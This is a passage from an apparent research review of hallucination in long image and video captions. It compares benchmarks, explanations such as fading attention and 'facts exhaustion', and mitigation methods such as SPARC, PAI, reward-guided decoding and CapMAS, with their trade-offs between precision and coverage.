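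The two correlations of about 0.9 are for whole models, and averaging over many captions removes most of the noise that affects a single caption, so they don't show that those benchmarks are more accurate than the others. For single captions, DCScore's correlation is 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the next-best metric that Ye and colleagues tested and 0.05 for CIDEr.

The human judges also answered different questions. In the Omni-Cloze study they rated only how detailed the captions were, so the 0.91 isn't evidence that Omni-Cloze's hallucination rate matches human opinion. Lee and colleagues excluded pairs of captions that were about equally factual, which makes agreement easier. They report no human comparison for their coverage score.

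Ye and colleagues also tested DCScore with different kinds of reference. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.55 with short COCO-style references, 0.65 with detailed references written by GPT-4o and 0.66 with detailed human ones. Detailed machine-written references were therefore almost as good as human ones, at least for ranking captions. Removing the credit for true details missing from the human references lowered the correlation from 0.66 to 0.62.

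### FACTS Multimodal: passing two tests at once

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four factuality benchmarks from Google. One of them, FACTS Multimodal, has about 1,500 questions about images, and nearly half of the public ones ask for a description. Others ask a model to identify an object or read a chart, so many answers depend on knowledge of the world as well as on the image.

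For each question, people wrote a list of facts and marked some of them as essential. A judge model then gives each answer two verdicts:

- **Coverage**: the answer includes the essential facts.
- **No contradiction**: nothing in the answer contradicts the listed facts, common knowledge or the image.

An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both tests. When Cheng and colleagues validated the judge, they set the pass threshold for coverage at 50% of the essential facts, so an answer may be able to pass with some essential facts missing.

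In one example, a model described a mural of the letters A to I, in which a yellow H and I spell "hi". The description covered all four essential facts but said the artist's signature was in white text in the corner of the mural, when it was in black text below. The answer failed because of this error, even though it didn't need to mention the signature. This scheme gives no credit for extra true details and can fail an answer for a false one, whereas DCScore rewards extra true details.

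These are the results from the paper, in percent. The last column is coverage minus no contradiction.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | No contradiction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9 | 67.7 | 58.8 | +8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 68.4 | 57.3 | +11.1 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 59.9 | 64.7 | −4.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.8 | 58.3 | 65.0 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.5 | 58.8 | 65.1 | −6.3 |
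| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.0 | 64.8 | 53.9 | +10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 57.3 | 62.2 | −4.9 |
| o3 | 39.9 | 62.2 | 55.7 | +6.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 62.1 | 51.1 | +11.0 |
| o4 mini | 34.5 | 59.1 | 47.6 | +11.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.1 | 54.6 | 49.2 | +5.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 31.1 | 56.0 | 42.6 | +13.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28.6 | 50.2 | 46.2 | +4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 25.7 | 57.8 | 32.0 | +25.8 |
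| Grok 4 Fast | 17.7 | 50.9 | 22.0 | +28.9 |

Models differ in which quality they favour. Cheng and colleagues note that Gemini models lean towards coverage and GPT models towards avoiding contradictions. OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini also lean towards coverage, and the Grok models lean furthest towards coverage.

In the table, Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 have almost the same coverage, but GPT-4.1 avoids contradictions in 62% of its answers and Grok 4 in only 32%. This gap isn't a matter of preference, because Grok 4's additional errors don't come with more coverage. Answer length may explain part of the difference, since one contradiction fails the whole answer and a longer answer has more chances to contain one. CHAIRs has a similar rule, where one invented object counts against the whole caption.

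The judge's errors make the absolute numbers uncertain. Measured against human annotations, it caught 78% of contradictions, but about 37% of its contradiction verdicts were wrong. Its estimates of how many essential facts an answer covered correlated at 0.64 with human estimates.

Kaggle, a data science competition platform, keeps about half of the questions private and runs the public leaderboard, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained at the launch on 9 December 2025. On 25 March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still first with 46.86%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter on AI leaderboards. Newer models have come out since then.

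### What a single score hides

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are less than three points apart on FACTS accuracy, which is within the margin of error, but figures derived from the table show that they fail for different reasons. About 21% of Gemini's answers covered the essential facts but contradicted something, and 12% contradicted nothing but were incomplete. GPT-5's figures were 16% and 21%. A developer would try to fix different things in the two models, and a user who can easily check an answer might prefer Gemini's kind of failure.

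The method of merging can also decide which model wins. These are two of the models that Lee and colleagues tested, with the mean and F1 of their two scores:

| Model | Factuality | Coverage | Mean | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2-8B | 85.2 | 13.4 | 49.3 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.3 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 39.6 |

Idefics2 scores higher than LLaVA-1.5 on the mean but much lower on F1. When asked for a very detailed description, Idefics2 makes few claims and gets most of them right, while LLaVA-1.5 describes more and is wrong far more often. Neither average shows this difference. A merged score is useful for producing a single ranking, but it should appear next to the two scores it combines so that readers can apply their own weights.

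### Can models find the errors in a long caption?

All of these methods depend on a model that can recognise a false claim. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version of that task, in which a model reads a whole caption and marks the exact words that are wrong.

They had Gemini 3 Pro describe 1,000 images, 200 of each of five types, in captions that average about 200 words. The prompts asked for visual facts that a reader could verify, not for mood or interpretation. Professional annotators then corrected the errors while changing as little of the wording as possible, so that comparing the two versions shows which words were wrong. The share of captions with at least one error varied widely:

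| Image type | Captions with an error |
|---|---|
| Film posters | 90% |
| Film frames | 88% |
| Software screenshots | 68% |
| Charts | 41% |
| Natural scenes | 26% |

These rates probably overstate how often Gemini 3 Pro makes errors on ordinary images, because the researchers chose images likely to cause hallucinations.

The models under test had to copy each caption and put tags around the wrong words. The open model Qwen3.5-397B had the best F1, 0.13. It found about 16% of the wrong words, and only about 15% of the words it marked were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 0.07. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.10 on the captions it had written.

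Misread text was the easiest kind of error to find, and Gemini 3 Pro located 40% of the misread words. Most models found less than 15% of the words that gave a wrong spatial relation, the most common kind of error. Models also missed plausible errors. One caption placed the Safari icon in the dock of a Mac screenshot, where it usually appears, but the icon was absent and most models didn't detect the error.

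Artificial errors were much easier to find than real ones. Wang and colleagues had one model insert errors into the corrected captions and another look for them without seeing the image. They discarded the errors that the second model caught, so that the rest should be detectable only by looking at the image. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 was 0.66 on inserted errors, compared with 0.12 on real ones. A judge that does well on inserted errors may therefore miss most real ones. Inserted errors are still useful for comparing judges, since models rank in nearly the same order on both kinds (a correlation of 0.86).

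Some of the difficulty comes from reading the caption as a whole. Lee and colleagues had people label the objects in long captions by LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, as real or invented, and compared ways of telling them apart. The probability LLaVA-NeXT gave each object while writing was little better than chance, ranking an invented object as more doubtful than a real one in 57.5% of pairs. Asking the same model about each object separately, as in "Is there a dog in the photo?", raised this to 81.4%. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* found a similar gap with a different test. DCScore also asks its judge about each claim separately, so its judge probably catches more errors than the DetailVerifyBench scores suggest.

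## Do longer descriptions contain more errors?

Longer descriptions usually contain more errors. When one model writes captions of different lengths, a larger share of the claims in the longer captions also tends to be false. The share matters more than the total because a longer caption tends to contain more errors even if its extra claims are just as reliable.

### Detail and error within one model

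Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write detailed captions with no limit on length. Longer captions captured more of the fine details, but a larger share of the details they mentioned was wrong. The researchers call this "co-growth". Because Gemini set the length of each caption, the longer ones probably describe busier scenes, which may account for some of the errors.

*HalluCXR* (2026) sorted models' answers about chest X-rays into five groups by length. From the shortest group to the longest, 59%, 35%, 75%, 93% and 97% of answers contained a hallucination. As with CHAIRs, part of this rise would occur even if every claim were equally reliable. The shortest group did worse than the second because it included many outputs from BiomedCLIP, a model whose answers were short and often wrong.

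Training can change how fast errors grow as descriptions get longer. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) retrained LLaVA-NeXT to hallucinate less, and the new version had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original had at 40%. In *EVA-Cap* (2026), a training reward for mentioning more events lengthened a model's video captions from 633 to 748 tokens on average. The captions covered substantially more events, while hallucinations per 1,000 tokens barely changed, from 8.2 to 8.1. Because this rate is measured per token, padding could hide a small rise in errors per claim, but the extra length clearly didn't cause a large increase in errors.

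### Comparing different models

The link between detail and error is much weaker across models. Ma and colleagues collected published results on a video captioning test that counts the events each model misses and the events it hallucinates, in both picture and sound. These are seven of the 11 models:

| Model | Missed | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 56.8% | 8.9% |
| video-SALMONN-13B | 52.1% | 26.6% |
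| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 44.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| Omni-Captioner-7B | 17.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| video-SALMONN 2-7B | 10.0% | 12.9% |

Video-SALMONN 2 misses far fewer events than VideoLLaMA2 but hallucinates somewhat more, which fits the expected trade-off. But the older video-SALMONN is worse than video-SALMONN 2 on both counts. Ma and colleagues call the miss and hallucination rates "inherently a trade-off", yet the correlation between them across all 11 models is about 0.02. A better model can improve both rates, even if any single model has to trade one for the other. Small differences in the table mean little, because the figures come from different papers and some models, including GPT-4o, had no access to the sound.

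A system that gathers more evidence can give more detail with fewer errors. In Ma and colleagues' Omni-Detective, a language model queries other models and tools that examine a recording, then writes a description. When the researchers allowed more queries, the share of correct details on their Omni-Cloze test rose and the share of wrong ones fell. The share of wrong details levelled off after five or six queries, while the share of correct ones kept rising. The test passages came from the same pipeline, so the results probably overstate the improvement.

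### Does fading attention to the image cause the errors?

The most common explanation is that the image loses influence as the caption grows. To choose each token, a model assigns a weight to every image token and every text token so far. These weights, called attention, sum to 1.

In *Visual Attention Never Fades*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) recorded LLaVA-1.5's attention weights while it wrote 3,000 captions. As the captions grew, the share of attention on the image fell sharply, and what remained shifted towards irrelevant parts of the image. The researchers argue that the added text can't fully explain the fall, because image tokens still far outnumber text tokens. They designed a correction, SPARC, to counter it. *IKOD* (2025) found a decline in the image's share of attention in all eight models it tested, including the more recent Qwen3-VL. Between the start and the end of a caption,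 that share fell by 26% in one model and by 53% to 80% in the others.

The decline is therefore well established, but it may not be what causes hallucinations. *Conscious Gaze* (2025) reports that 67% of one model's hallucinations came after the image's share of attention had dropped below 20%. That figure means little without knowing how much of the caption also came after that point. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) also finds that fading attention is statistically associated with hallucination. *AdaIAT* compared about 22,000 mentions of real objects with 9,500 of invented ones and found that the real ones typically received 1 to 1.5 times as much image attention.

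Position in the caption could by itself explain why real objects get more image attention than invented ones. Suppose the image gets 30% of the model's attention early in a caption and 10% late, whether or not the object is real. If 60% of real objects and 30% of invented ones come early, image attention averages 22% for real objects and 16% for invented ones. That is about 1.4 times as much for real objects, even though attention has no effect on accuracy in this example.

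*HaloProbe* (2026) compared real and invented objects at the same position in the caption and found that the invented ones received as much image attention as the real ones, and often more. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated outputs from LLaVA-1.5 and found no significant difference in total image attention.

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify invented objects by the image's share of attention. For LLaVA-1.5, this method ranked an invented object as more suspicious than a real one in 45% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. It did better for Qwen-VL (57%) and MiniGPT-4 (64%). Treating objects mentioned later as more suspicious gave about 71% for all three models.

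The pattern of attention may matter more than the amount. Zheng and colleagues added "There is also" to the end of finished captions, which prompted the models to name more objects, many of them invented. Objects in the original caption were more likely to be invented if their attention maps resembled those of the added objects. When an invented object was compared with a real one, this similarity was higher for the invented object in 76% to 82% of pairs.

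Attention to earlier text isn't necessarily harmful. *AdaIAT* found that models attend more to the text they have already written when naming real objects than when naming invented ones, perhaps because that text summarises the relevant parts of the image. And if raising attention to the image reduces errors, that doesn't prove that too little attention to the image caused them. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) points out that raising attention to the image necessarily lowers it elsewhere, so the benefit could come from lowering attention to other inputs.

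### Do early errors lead to later ones?

A model treats its own earlier words as context, so one error can lead to another. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this in text models by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often got wrong and then justified with further false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore had the knowledge to avoid many of these false claims, but made them to support an earlier answer.

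Captions can go wrong in the same way. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model misread the title of the arcade game "Cruis'n World" as "Crashin' World", then suggested that the game was a version of Crash Bandicoot. In an example from Feng and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a photograph, but only four when the researchers hid the first sentence of its caption. The researchers blame earlier words such as "several".

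The best evidence in captioning comes from changing the early text while keeping the image the same. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) removed invented objects from the second sentence of captions. Later sentences then contained fewer invented objects and more real ones.

In text, the effect of an early error on later ones can fade quickly. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies from memory and checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google results. They then put an error in the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date, and had the model continue. The share of supported facts fell from 97% to 83% in the first sentence, but only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second. Across all the text after the first sentence, it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. In unaltered biographies,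 a false fact made the next fact somewhat more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), but had no significant effect on facts after that.

Captions could still contain longer chains of errors than biographies. Once a caption includes an invented dog, a lead, a bowl or an owner becomes more plausible, whereas a wrong birth date in a biography is less likely to lead to other errors.

### Running out of easy things to describe

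Models usually describe the obvious things first. Feng and colleagues found that the objects models name get smaller as a caption goes on. Small objects are harder to identify, so accuracy could fall even if length itself had no effect. Part of the measured fall may also come from CHAIR counting correctly named small objects as errors.

Zhao and colleagues separated these effects for text. The precision of GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% when they asked for 100 words to 90.5% when they asked for 500. They ran two further tests to find out why:

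- **More text beforehand.** GPT-4o wrote a section about the person's early life, followed by a 200-word section about their career. Lengthening the first section from about 100 to 400 words barely changed the precision of the second, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- **More text on one topic.** GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on a single topic or 200 words on each of two topics. Across prompts, both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Splitting the text between two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

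Both results suggest that the model used up its more reliable facts and then moved on to doubtful ones. Zhao and colleagues call this "facts exhaustion". They tested only one model, and it was recalling facts instead of describing a source.

Zheng and colleagues ran similar experiments with images. They reasoned that a model with less left to describe should start hallucinating sooner. On 500 COCO images, they either cropped the image to a central square covering about a third of its area, or gave the model two sentences of description and asked for other details. Both changes moved hallucinations towards the start of the response, and supplying more sentences moved them earlier still. Hallucinations became more likely at the same point in the response when there was less left to describe, so position alone can't explain them.

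Other explanations are possible. Cropping cuts through objects and makes them harder to recognise, and supplied text can mislead a model as well as cover the easy content before the model starts writing. The researchers measured where hallucinations appeared, not whether the overall error rate rose.

In one study, many of the hallucinated objects were predictable. When models received five different prompts for each image, only 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one of the five responses. Once a model runs out of visible objects to describe, it seems to add ones it associates with the scene.

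### Training on long captions

Running out of accurate content leads to errors only if the model keeps writing. A model ends a caption by selecting a special end-of-sequence token. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue that overly detailed training captions discourage models from selecting this token.

Suppose a training caption continues with a detail too small for the model to make out. Standard training raises the probability of the next word in that caption and lowers the probability of everything else, including the end token. The model therefore learns to keep writing when it has nothing more to report. Yue and colleagues changed the calculation at every position where the training caption continues:

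$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's score for token $j$ and $y$ is the next word of the training caption. The sum leaves out the end token, so training no longer lowers that token's probability. Where the caption ends, training works as usual.

This only helps if the model can detect when a description is complete. To test this, Yue and colleagues changed the input to LLaVA-1.5 without changing the length of the text. Adding noise to the image made the model more likely to stop, while attaching a second image or hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption made it less likely. Whether the model stops therefore depends partly on how much of the image the caption has covered, not just on the caption's length.

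With the new calculation, one more round of training shortened LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions by about a quarter. CHAIRi fell from 15.4% to 11.3%, and object recall from 77.1% to 74.3%. Truncating the original captions or penalising length gave a worse trade-off between hallucination and recall.

Yue and colleagues also tried removing a fifth of the training examples and training the older LLaVA-7B on the rest:

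| Examples removed | Average caption length | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Those that most discourage stopping | 45.5 | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| A random fifth | 68.9 | 11.8% | 61.9% |
| Those that least discourage stopping | 100.6 | 18.9% | 68.6% |

In the last row, the model's captions became 74% longer, although the average length of the training examples hardly changed. The extra text raised recall by only 3.8 points and CHAIRi by 5.1. Removing examples at random also lowered CHAIRi by 2 points, so not all of the improvement in the second row comes from removing the right ones.

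These results help explain why captions run too long, but not why the extra claims are false. The account therefore works best alongside the idea that models run out of easy content.

### Errors in the middle, vagueness at the end

All of these explanations might suggest that captions get steadily worse. Hu and colleagues tested this with six captioning models on 198 images from ImageInWords and DOCCI. A language model split a detailed human description of each image into claims. A judge model then marked whether the caption supported, contradicted or omitted each claim, and quoted the relevant words. This gave every sentence one of three labels:

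- **Supported**: it agrees with at least one claim.
- **Contradicted**: it conflicts with at least one claim and agrees with none.
- **Generic**: it does neither.

The researchers divided each caption's sentences into quarters and gave extra weight to visual details and interactions. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Quarter | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
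| First | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Second | 45% | 47% | 7% |
| Third | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Last | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Contradictions peaked in the middle of the caption, where models add finer details, and the end became vague. Hu and colleagues summarise this with two effect sizes. If $H_q$ and $G_q$ are the contradicted and generic shares in quarter $q$, then

$$D_{\text{mid}} = \frac{H_2 + H_3}{2} - H_1, \qquad D_{\text{tail}} = G_4 - G_1$$

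The table gives both in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and the change in contradictions from the first quarter to the last.

| Captions by | $D_{\text{mid}}$ | $D_{\text{tail}}$ | Contradictions, last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | +7.5 (3.2 to 11.6) | +13.8 (11.0 to 16.9) | −2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.5 (3.6 to 9.3) | +12.2 (9.8 to 14.9) | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +8.7 (5.5 to 12.0) | +23.0 (19.9 to 26.4) | −1.8 |
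| InternVL3.5-8B | +6.6 (3.2 to 10.0) | +9.0 (6.3 to 11.8) | +4.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | +9.5 (6.0 to 12.7) | +11.0 (7.7 to 14.3) | +9.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +21.6 (16.2 to 26.3) | +38.0 (31.5 to 45.0) | −2.7 |
| People | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.0) | −1.3 (−2.8 to 0.4) | +0.1 |

The models' average effects are +10.1 and +17.8 points. In three of the six models, the last quarter had fewer contradictions than the first. Hu and colleagues conclude that errors don't simply accumulate, because models often stop making concrete claims near the end. They used this diagnosis to design a training reward called PAGER.

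Their conclusion depends on counting generic sentences in the total. Without them, the share of content that is contradicted rises from 41% in the first quarter of the caption to 51% in the second, 52% in the third and 54% in the last. All six models have a higher share in the last quarter than in the first. The end of a caption therefore contains fewer specific claims, but they are no more reliable than those in the middle.

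This reading would be wrong if many of the generic sentences were correct details missing from the human description. Two volunteers checked about 100 such sentences from the last quarter of Qwen3-VL-4B's captions. They judged 88% to be filler, 8% correct and 4% false, so missing details probably have little effect on the result, at least for that model. Volunteers also checked 150 contradicted sentences from all six models against the images and found that 93% were wrong. The volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, but didn't know which model had written each sentence.

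The human control is much weaker than it looks, because Hu and colleagues checked each human description against claims extracted from that same description, which almost guaranteed near-perfect agreement. The control shows that the scoring method doesn't create the pattern by itself, but not that people stay accurate to the end of a long description. Testing people's accuracy would require checking one person's description against another person's, or against the image.

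Stronger models also end their descriptions vaguely. $D_{\text{tail}}$ was +13.2 points for GPT-5.5 and +12.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, similar to Qwen-Plus. In an unweighted comparison of Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, endings became less vague with size ($D_{\text{tail}}$ fell from 26.9 to 18.0 points), but the rise in errors in the middle did not shrink ($D_{\text{mid}}$ increased slightly, from 9.6 to 11.2).

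### Telling length apart from difficulty

Position studies can't separate the effect of length from that of harder content, because the content of an ordinary caption gets harder as the caption gets longer. To separate them, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed. With the beagle photograph, a researcher could ask the model to describe the side table first in one caption and last in another.

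| Experiment | If length causes errors | If harder content causes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the same object first or last | More errors when it comes last | Equal errors in both positions |
| Put more accurate text before the same object | Errors increase with the amount of text | No change |
| Request the same length for sparse and busy images | Equal errors | More errors for sparse images, which run out of easy content sooner |

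To separate the effect of length from that of misleading context, the second experiment should use two versions of the text, equal in length, one accurate and one with errors. If only the version with errors leads to more errors later, the cause is the earlier mistakes, not the amount of text.

Zhao and colleagues' test with the career section is a text version of the second experiment, and it found that length had almost no effect. Zheng and colleagues' test with cropped images is close to the third experiment, but they didn't hold response length fixed. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* says the evidence for vision-language models is thinner than the evidence for text models. None of these captioning studies varied the order in which a model described the same objects.

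LLaVA-NeXT rejected many of its own invented objects when Lee, Yoon and colleagues asked about each one separately, so difficulty can't simply mean that the model can't tell what is in the image. My best guess is that captions get less accurate mainly because models keep writing after they run out of easy content, and that earlier errors make some of the later ones worse.

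## Do methods that reduce hallucination also reduce detail?

Many methods that reduce hallucination also make a model mention less of the image. The exceptions usually take more computing time because they generate several versions of each sentence, check claims one at a time or gather more evidence. Some of these methods work while the model writes a caption and others work after it has finished, and most leave the captioning model unchanged.

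### Measuring coverage as well as errors

Jung and colleagues tested four existing methods and their own, SPARC, on LLaVA-1.5. They measured coverage as well as precision, using the objects in COCO images, and averaged the results over five random samples of 500 images.

| Method | What it does | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.7% | 79.5% | 82.0 |
| OPERA | Penalises heavy reliance on a few earlier tokens | 84.5% | 78.8% | 81.6 |
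| VCD | Favours words that become less likely when noise hides the image | 83.2% | 77.5% | 80.3 |
| Volcano | Has the model criticise and revise its draft | 87.6% | 77.8% | 82.4 |
| PAI | Strengthens attention to the whole image | 90.6% | 72.4% | 80.5 |
| SPARC | Strengthens attention to selected parts of the image | 87.7% | 80.0% | 83.7 |

All four existing methods lowered coverage. Jung and colleagues conclude that such methods trade coverage for precision, but only Volcano and PAI raised precision. OPERA and VCD slightly lowered both.

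PAI cut errors the most, from 15.3% of object mentions to 9.4%, but it also lowered coverage by seven points. Much of the drop in errors may come from naming fewer objects. In Lee's test of the same model, ending captions early also reduced both errors and coverage. A straight line between the results for Lee's full-length and shortened captions gives an error rate of about 10% at PAI's coverage, close to PAI's 9.4%. PAI may be little better than cutting captions short, although the two tests weren't identical.

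*FADE* (2026) reports a more extreme case on LLaVA-1.5. The method VISTA cut the share of captions with an invented object from 49.8% to 19.2%, the lowest among the existing methods compared, but coverage also fell from 80.6% to 62.6%. Another method, VCD, raised the share of captions with an invented object to 58.6%.

### Why stronger attention can narrow a caption

PAI tries to counter the image's declining share of attention as a caption grows. Before a model computes its attention weights, it gives every token a score. PAI raises the score $A_j$ of each image token $j$:

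$$A_j \leftarrow A_j + \alpha |A_j|$$

The increase is proportional to the existing score, so it widens the gaps between positive scores. Suppose two image tokens have scores of 4 and 2, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Their scores become 6 and 3. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the first token's weight goes from about 7 times the second's to about 20 times.

Some image tokens attract heavy attention throughout a caption, whether or not they are relevant to what the model is describing, and PAI's formula strengthens those too. When Jung and colleagues applied the formula to LLaVA-1.5, the pattern of attention over the image barely changed from one step to the next. Sentences within a caption also became more alike in content, according to a language model that compared them. The nearly fixed attention would explain the loss of coverage, since a model that keeps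 attending to the same places has fewer new objects to describe.

SPARC instead strengthens tokens whose attention has just risen. For each image token, it keeps a running average of recent attention, $\tilde{a}_j$, and compares the current attention $a_j$ with it:

$$r_j = \frac{a_j - \tilde{a}_j}{\tilde{a}_j}$$

For LLaVA-1.5, SPARC selects tokens with $r_j$ above 1.5, meaning those that receive more than 2.5 times their recent average attention. In the photograph of the sleeping beagle, a token showing the sofa might receive a steady 5% of the attention, and SPARC would ignore it. If a token showing the mug jumped from 0.2% to 0.6% when the model began to describe the side table, $r_j$ would be 2 and SPARC would select it.

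Each selection multiplies the token's influence on later steps by 1.1, so ten selections multiply it by about 2.6. The boost therefore grows as the caption gets longer, when the image would otherwise lose influence.

SPARC raised precision by 3.0 points and coverage by 0.5, and was the only method in the table that didn't reduce coverage. The coverage gain is small, but human judges who compared 100 captions also preferred SPARC's to the original model's for both precision and coverage. Strengthening attention to the whole image gave slightly higher precision than SPARC but lower coverage.

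Lee and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SPARC, tested it claim by claim using their own factuality and coverage scores and got a different result. SPARC raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 34.3 to 44.9 but lowered its factuality from 52.8 to 50.2. VCD also raised coverage and lowered factuality in this test.

CHAIR-style precision counts only objects, so it would miss any false colours or positions in SPARC's extra detail. The two tests also scored different captions, because Lee and colleagues merged five captions of each image into one before scoring. SPARC improved coverage in both tests but improved precision only in the test limited to objects.

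### Choosing each sentence with two rewards

*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* presents a method that lets the user set the balance between precision and coverage. It builds a caption one sentence at a time:

1. The captioning model writes $k$ candidates for the next sentence.
2. A second model gives each candidate, together with the caption so far, a hallucination reward $r_{\text{hal}}$. The reward is close to 1 if the text seems free of invented objects and close to 0 if it doesn't.
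3. An object detector lists the objects in the image. The recall reward $r_{\text{rec}}$ is the share of them that the text mentions.
4. The program adds the candidate with the highest combined score $s$ to the caption.
5. The process repeats until the model ends the caption.

The combined score is

$$s = w \cdot r_{\text{hal}} + (1-w) \cdot r_{\text{rec}}$$

where the user chooses $w$ between 0 and 1.

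Suppose a caption already mentions the beagle and the sofa, and the detector has found six objects: the dog, the sofa, the ball, the table, the mug and the books. Candidate A for the next sentence is "A red ball lies on the floor", with a hallucination reward of 0.9. Candidate B mentions the ball, the table, the mug and the books, but adds a pair of slippers that isn't there, so its hallucination reward is 0.5. The recall rewards are 3/6 for A and 6/6 for B. If the hallucination reward has weight $w=0.75$ and recall has the rest, A wins by 0.80 to 0.63. At $w=0.25$, B wins by 0.88 to 0.60.

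The researchers tested the method on LLaVA-1.5 with 30 candidates per sentence. In the table, "ordinary" decoding means choosing the most likely token at each step.

| Setting | COCO: CHAIRi | COCO: coverage | Effect on COCO | AMBER: CHAIR | AMBER: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.05% | 81.30% | – | 7.6% | 49.3% |
| $w=1$ | 4.53% | 76.04% | Fewer errors, less coverage | 3.4% | 52.4% |
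| $w=0.75$ | 4.76% | 76.84% | Fewer errors, less coverage | 3.2% | 56.7% |
| $w=0.5$ | 5.34% | 78.63% | Fewer errors, less coverage | 4.4% | 60.8% |
| $w=0.25$ | 7.67% | 81.56% | Fewer errors, same coverage | 6.5% | 63.8% |
| $w=0$ | 24.20% | 85.23% | More errors, more coverage | 14.8% | 64.3% |

On COCO, $w=0.25$ halves the error rate and leaves coverage essentially unchanged. Higher settings increase precision but reduce coverage, though their error rate is much lower than that of early stopping at the same coverage. At the coverage of $w=1$, the straight line through Lee's early-stopping results gives an error rate of about 12%, compared with 4.5% for $w=1$.

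On AMBER, every setting except $w=0$ improves both qualities. One likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5 already names most of the objects on COCO's short list but only half of those on AMBER's longer one, so AMBER leaves more room for improvement. Even here, the share of responses with at least one invented object rises from 31.8% to 37.7% at $w=0.25$, because the responses name more objects.

For a photograph of an otter with two frisbees, ordinary decoding produced a caption that mentioned a "brown bear". At $w=1$, the caption correctly described a black otter and called the frisbees "two circular objects", which is accurate but less specific. At $w=0$, the caption named the otter and a frisbee but added a small boat and a disc golf course.

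On one A100 graphics processor, an average caption took 1.35 seconds with ordinary decoding, 6.8 seconds with 10 candidates per sentence and 14.8 seconds with 30. With $w=1$, ten candidates were enough to bring CHAIRi down to 5.8%. Choosing sentence by sentence is also far more efficient than choosing between finished captions, since five candidates per sentence gave a lower error rate than the best of 30 finished captions.

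LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, makes many errors that a method can remove. Llama-3.2-Vision, from 2024, started with a CHAIRi of only 5.8% on COCO. At $w=0.5$ this fell to 4.8%, while coverage stayed at 71.5%. On AMBER, the same setting lowered the error rate from 6.1% to 4.8% and raised coverage from 66.0% to 68.9%. The gains are smaller than LLaVA-1.5's, but coverage did not fall on either benchmark. Both rewards concern only objects, so these results don't show whether the captions' colours, counts and positions became more accurate.

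### Correcting a finished caption

Lee and colleagues built a system, CapMAS, that corrects a caption after a model has written it:

1. A language model splits the draft into claims.
2. A vision-language model receives the image and one claim at a time, and judges whether the claim is true or false.
3. The program rejects claims whose support falls below a threshold.
4. A language model rewrites the draft without the rejected claims.

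The threshold controls how cautious the system is. These are the results for captions by LLaVA-NeXT-7B, with the same model checking its own claims:

| Threshold | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.9 | 47.9 |
| Loose | 72.2 | 46.9 |
| Medium | 76.9 | 43.7 |
| Strict | 76.8 | 40.0 |

The loose threshold raises factuality by 12 points and lowers coverage by one point. Moving from the medium to the strict threshold lowers coverage by almost four more points without improving factuality, so the additional claims removed are about as accurate as those kept. Lee and colleagues tuned the threshold on five examples, so it carries no statistical guarantee about the remaining errors.

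A weaker model can correct a stronger one. When the open model InternVL-Chat-V1.5 checked captions by GPT-4V, factuality rose from 77.1 to 82.1 and coverage stayed at 53.5. With LLaVA-NeXT-13B as the checker, factuality reached 85.3 but coverage fell to 48.4, because the checker rejected details that GPT-4V had recognised correctly.

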